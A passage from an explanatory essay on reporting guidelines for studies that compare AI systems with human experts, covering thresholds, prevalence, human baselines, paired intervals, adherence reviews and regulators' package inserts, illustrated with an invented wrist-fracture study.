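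A claim that patients or doctors do better with AI needs a randomised trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI, 2020) adds 14 items to the general guideline for reporting trials. Trial reports must explain, for example, how the AI's output affected decisions, which in the Swedish trial included how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording how clinicians review, override or act on AI's advice from early on, instead of waiting for proof of its accuracy. That seems wise, since physicians who could consult GPT-4 did worse on the unreleased diagnostic cases than GPT-4 did alone.

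### Thresholds, patients and answer keys

In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) ask authors to define and justify every cut-off, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory". This would let readers of the melanoma study see that its higher specificity came from an exploratory threshold. In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) similarly ask model developers to explain "how the thresholds were identified".

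STARD requires authors to report whether their patients formed "a consecutive, random, or convenience series". A consecutive series includes everyone eligible who came to the clinic, while a convenience series includes whoever was easy to get. Authors should also describe how severe the disease was in the people who had it and what was wrong with the people who didn't. These two items cover much of what this field calls case mix.

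Neither list has an item named prevalence, but readers can calculate the prevalence in the test from what authors report under either one. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors report how many participants were "with and without the outcome", and under STARD they provide a "cross tabulation", meaning a two-by-two table or its equivalent. Both lists require authors to describe the system's intended use, but neither explicitly requires the prevalence in the place where people will use it. A paper could therefore satisfy both lists without showing that most of the flags would be wrong in practice.

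Authors must describe the reference standard "in sufficient detail to allow replication" and disclose whether the people who applied it knew the test result. A detailed description matters a great deal for mammography AI, because its measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow the women after screening.

Studies of language models need to report extra items because a model's name identifies it only loosely and its answers depend on the instructions it receives. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists items from TRIPOD-LLM and a similar checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM. They include the model's exact version, the date of use, the full prompts, the number of attempts at each question and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

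### The people on the other side

The medical guidelines contain far more about the test and the patients than about the experts compared with the AI. Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for such comparisons when the AI is a general-purpose model. They based it on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation, and it covers how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. Researchers can use it both to plan a study and to write one up.

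A comparison must report who the people were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what instructions they received. Scores from Mechanical Turk workers don't show how well judges predict reoffending. Pay and instructions matter because they affect effort. Someone who earns a few dollars for judging 50 defendants has little reason to think hard about each one, and Microsoft asked the doctors in its study to complete as many cases as possible, which may have led them to spend less effort on each.

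A comparison should report what training the human participants had, because training can raise a human score just as a better prompt can raise a model's. In the reoffending experiments, feedback raised human scores. The comparison should also report the tools and time participants had, since the doctors in Microsoft's study did much better with textbooks and online references.

The AI and the experts should also answer the same questions. If they can't, the researchers should at least compare the AI's score on the shared questions with its score on the full set, as Microsoft's researchers did in 2025. The human score also needs a margin of error that reflects the number of people as well as the number of questions, because four radiologists are a small sample however many X-rays they read.

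### Stating the claim before the test

Researchers in other fields that use machine learning can follow REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues. *REFORMS checklist template* starts with the population "about which the scientific claim is made". Researchers then have to justify why their data represent that population and why they chose their baselines, and finally name contexts where they don't expect the findings to hold. REFORMS goes further here than STARD 2015, which has researchers discuss limitations but doesn't require them to match the claim to the sample step by step. OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4 would have been hard to publish under REFORMS, because OpenAI would have had to state that the population was February's bar candidates and explain why.

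*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automatically graded tests of language models. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they choose a test. If they use a language model as a grader, they should check its marks against human judgement on a representative sample, as Microsoft's physicians did with the Judge.

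The network also warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score. Trying ten prompts and reporting only the best score inflates the result, much as choosing the best-looking threshold does. As a starting point, the network suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final test.

A small test hardly has enough questions to split into a tuning set and a final set. If 25 of 100 questions are kept for the final set, a score of 70% on them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either side. The network acknowledges that the number of questions in each set matters more than each set's share of the total. Because experts' time is expensive, a comparison with them should usually use questions that no expert has answered for tuning and keep all the expert-answered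 ones for the final test.

The document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level, and studies of how much AI helps people. It therefore doesn't cover claims that a model beats virologists or can help novices in a laboratory. Evaluators can use its advice to produce a more reliable score, but they need other guidance to interpret it.

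### A minimum report

A reader needs nine things to judge a comparison between AI and experts, and most of them fit in a line or a small table. The invented study below illustrates them.

Researchers test an AI system that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. They use 1,000 X-rays from two hospitals, 300 of which show a fracture. Twenty emergency doctors each read a different 50 of these X-rays. The manufacturer set the AI's threshold beforehand, using X-rays from a third hospital. The researchers also decided in advance to report the AI's results at the doctors' specificity.

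| | Fractures found (of 300) | False alarms (of 700) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 240 | 70 | 80% | 90% |
| AI, manufacturer's threshold | 270 | 140 | 90% | 80% |
| AI, matched to the doctors | 249 | 70 | 83% | 90% |

Readers can complete the two-by-two table for each row by subtracting to get the missed fractures and the correct all-clears. Matching specificity cuts the AI's lead from ten points to three.

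The next table shows how often the two sides agreed on the 300 fractures at the matched threshold.

| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor found it | 219 | 21 |
| Doctor missed it | 30 | 30 |

The AI and the doctors disagreed on 51 fractures, and those cases give the AI a lead of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.7). A reader with only the two percentages would have to treat the results as coming from separate groups of patients, which would widen the interval to between −3.2 and 9.2. Even the paired interval is a little too narrow, because it ignores differences between the 20 doctors and treats the matched threshold as exact.

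The third column of the next table names a case in which each item would have changed the headline.

| What to report | The wrist study | A headline it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two tables for both sides | As above | DermaSensor's "96% Sensitivity", which left out a specificity of 20.7% |
| A threshold fixed in advance | Set on X-rays from a third hospital | The melanoma app's specificity of 84.5%, which was 60% at the threshold fixed in advance |
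| Results at matched specificity | AI 83%, doctors 80% | Mammography AI's pooled sensitivity, which equalled that of double reading but came with about five times as many false alarms |
| Prevalence in the test and in use | 30% and 15% | COMPAS's 89% accuracy on violence, where the base rate was 11% |
| Results by type of case | Displaced fractures: AI 171 of 180, doctors 174. Hairline fractures: AI 78 of 120, doctors 66 | Microsoft's "four times" as accurate, which came from puzzles with no healthy patients |
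| Comparison group and its tools | 20 emergency doctors with the patient's notes but no colleague to ask | GPT-4's top 10% on the bar exam, which was the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates |
| Scoring rule, with penalties | The reader must mark the right bone, and a mark on the wrong one counts as a miss. A CT scan gives the answer | o1-preview's 89% on management, where unnecessary tests lost no points |
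| Paired interval | Lead of 3 points (−1.7 to 7.7) | o1's lead over doctors on emergency patients, which rested on an unknown number of disagreements |
| A claim no wider than the test | Wrist X-rays from two hospitals, read by emergency doctors working alone | The claim that AI could turn amateurs into capable threat actors, based on written virology questions |

A hospital can use the rows on prevalence and type of case to estimate its own results. Suppose 15% of its wrist patients have a fracture and a fifth of those fractures are hairline, compared with two fifths in the test. If specificity stays at 90%, the AI's sensitivity would be 89.0% and the doctors' 88.3%. About 61% of the patients flagged by either the AI or the doctors would have a fracture, down from 78% for the AI and 77% for the doctors in the test. A fair headline for this study would be that the AI found 83% of wrist fractures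 and emergency doctors found 80% at the same false alarm rate, a difference that chance could explain.

The extra detail can also make the AI look better. In the wrist study, the AI found 12 more hairline fractures than the doctors, who missed almost half of them, so a hospital might want it as a second reader for those patients. A hospital that cares most about missed fractures might prefer the manufacturer's threshold, and could use net benefit to decide whether finding 30 more fractures is worth 70 more false alarms. Matching specificity can also make the AI look better, as it did in the comparison with non-expert dermatologists.

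Some items need adapting when the answers are free text. A diagnostic puzzle has no specificity to match, but researchers can give both sides the same maximum number of diagnoses, as in the o1 study's emergency experiment, and deduct points for harmful or wasteful steps. Instead of a threshold, they should fix the prompt, model version and number of attempts in advance. They also need a rule for counting refusals.

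### Do researchers follow the guidelines?

Most evidence on adherence comes from reviewers who check published papers against a list. Bossuyt and colleagues write that authors reported an average of 1.4 more items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, but that the situation was still "far from optimal".

Requiring a checklist seems to work somewhat better than recommending one. The journal Radiology made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, compared 39 diagnostic studies that Radiology published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29, but the improvement was very uneven.

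| Reported in the paper | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of how patients moved through the study | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% |
| Cut-offs of the test, and the reasons for them | 59% | 70% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat it | 62% | 63% |
| Intended sample size and how it was determined | 5% | 11% |
| Two-by-two table or equivalent | 5% | 11% |

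The two-by-two table is probably the most useful item for checking a headline, yet only three of the 27 papers from 2019 had one. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than a fifth of 114 papers in another journal, European Radiology, included one. Readers can sometimes rebuild the table from the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of patients. The comparison between 2015 and 2019 has no control group, so other changes over that period may explain part of the improvement.

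Randomised trials seem to report more completely. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials and found that the median trial satisfied 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. The median was 96% for the ten trials that cited CONSORT-AI and 84% for the 41 that cited no guideline. That gap doesn't prove the guideline helped, because careful authors are more likely both to cite a guideline and to report fully.

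Despite the 90% score, only 20% of the trials satisfied the item on which version of the algorithm the researchers had tested. Without the version, a hospital can't know whether the product on sale is the one that succeeded. The reviewers also counted items that did not apply as satisfied, which raised the score.

Reporting is much worse in language model studies. Suh and colleagues examined 246 such studies in radiology, published up to the end of 2024. Only 28% gave the exact model version, 41% the full prompts and 23% the number of attempts. Of the 47 studies that compared a model with human readers, 20 mentioned whether the readers were blinded. After the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline appeared in July 2024, the share of studies that gave full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. The review can't show whether the guideline had an effect, because it covers only the first five months after publication,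 and many authors must have finished their studies before they could have read it.

Smaller reviews also found little use of the guidelines. None of the 34 studies in *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* mentioned following TRIPOD. Of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, one cited a guideline for language models and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that authors often left out details of data and prompts and rarely shared their code.

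These reviews all measured what authors disclosed, so they can't show whether guidelines lead to better studies. A researcher who expects to disclose a threshold may choose it more carefully, which would improve the study's design. But sample size calculations were rare in Radiology, which suggests that this effect, if it exists, is weak for items that require more work.

### What a regulator publishes

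Hospitals often choose among approved products without reading the research papers. Clinicians usually look first at the package insert, the official document on a product's safety and performance. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's medical regulator had approved by the end of 2024.

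None of the 20 inserts gave complete information on the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the standalone tests, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Only three broke down results by equipment manufacturer, although the equipment can affect how many patients a system flags. One insert disclosed only that the product had met a 70% success criterion on 30 cases. Kikuchi and colleagues looked only at inserts, so manufacturers may publish more elsewhere.

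Some inserts are more informative than a typical press release. For example, the manufacturer of a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays reported results at two thresholds and the number of abnormal images, which is enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table for each threshold.

| Score counted as "yes" | Abnormal images found (of 106) | False alarms (of 191) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
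|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% confidence or more | 104 | 121 | 98.1% | 36.6% |
| 65% confidence or more | 57 | 16 | 53.8% | 91.6% |

A hospital that wants few false alarms can see at once that the product will miss almost half the abnormal images. Another insert, for a breast ultrasound system, lists 100% sensitivity per patient and 2.2% specificity. Eleven of the 12 inserts that described tests with doctors also gave the doctors' level of experience, so manufacturers can evidently describe a comparison group when they choose to.

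### Objections to checklists

Critics can fairly object that checklists reward form over substance. A diagram is easy to add after a study ends, and the use of diagrams in Radiology more than doubled while sample size calculations stayed rare. A total score makes this worse because it treats every item as equal. A trial report can satisfy 90% of CONSORT-AI and leave out the version of the AI. Journals could reduce the problem by refusing papers that lack any of a few essential items, such as the two-by-two tables, instead of asking authors to report as many items as possible. Kapoor and colleagues instead advise authors and referees to decide which items are relevant. That avoids pointless paperwork but gives authors an excuse to skip inconvenient items.

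The time that reporting takes is a more serious concern for developers who release a new model every few months. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the length of STARD-AI may discourage people from using it and that AI may develop faster than the guideline. Checking papers by hand is also slow, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes an ongoing study of whether language models can do it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

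Most of the minimum report takes little time, however. Once researchers have each side's answer to each case, they can produce the two-by-two tables, the breakdown by type of case and the paired intervals in an afternoon. Recording the prompt, the model version and the doctors' tools takes minutes. The human baseline is the expensive part. In *TasteVal*, an expert run cost more than 30 times as much as a run of the best model. But developers can spread that cost over many models if the questions stay private and the grading stays the same. SecureBio has compared several generations of models with the virologists' scores from 2025. The general items also stay relevant for years. Bossuyt and colleagues wrote the one on pre-specified thresholds nine years before the melanoma study, and it still applies to that study.

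Good reporting cannot repair a bad test set. Collins and colleagues, who wrote the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, state that it "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to separate tools for judging bias. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* describes two of these, QUADAS-AI and PROBAST+AI, which reviewers use to check, for example, whether researchers kept training and test patients apart and how they chose the threshold. Using a tool of this kind, the reviewers in *Cancer Risk Prediction* judged 94% of the 34 studies to be at high risk of bias in how researchers had tested the model, mostly because there was no outside data.

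A good report helps even when the test set is flawed, because readers can see the flaw and sometimes correct for it. If hairline fractures are too common in the wrist study, a hospital can reweight the results. Reweighting can't correct for patients who are missing altogether, such as the healthy people left out of Microsoft's puzzles.
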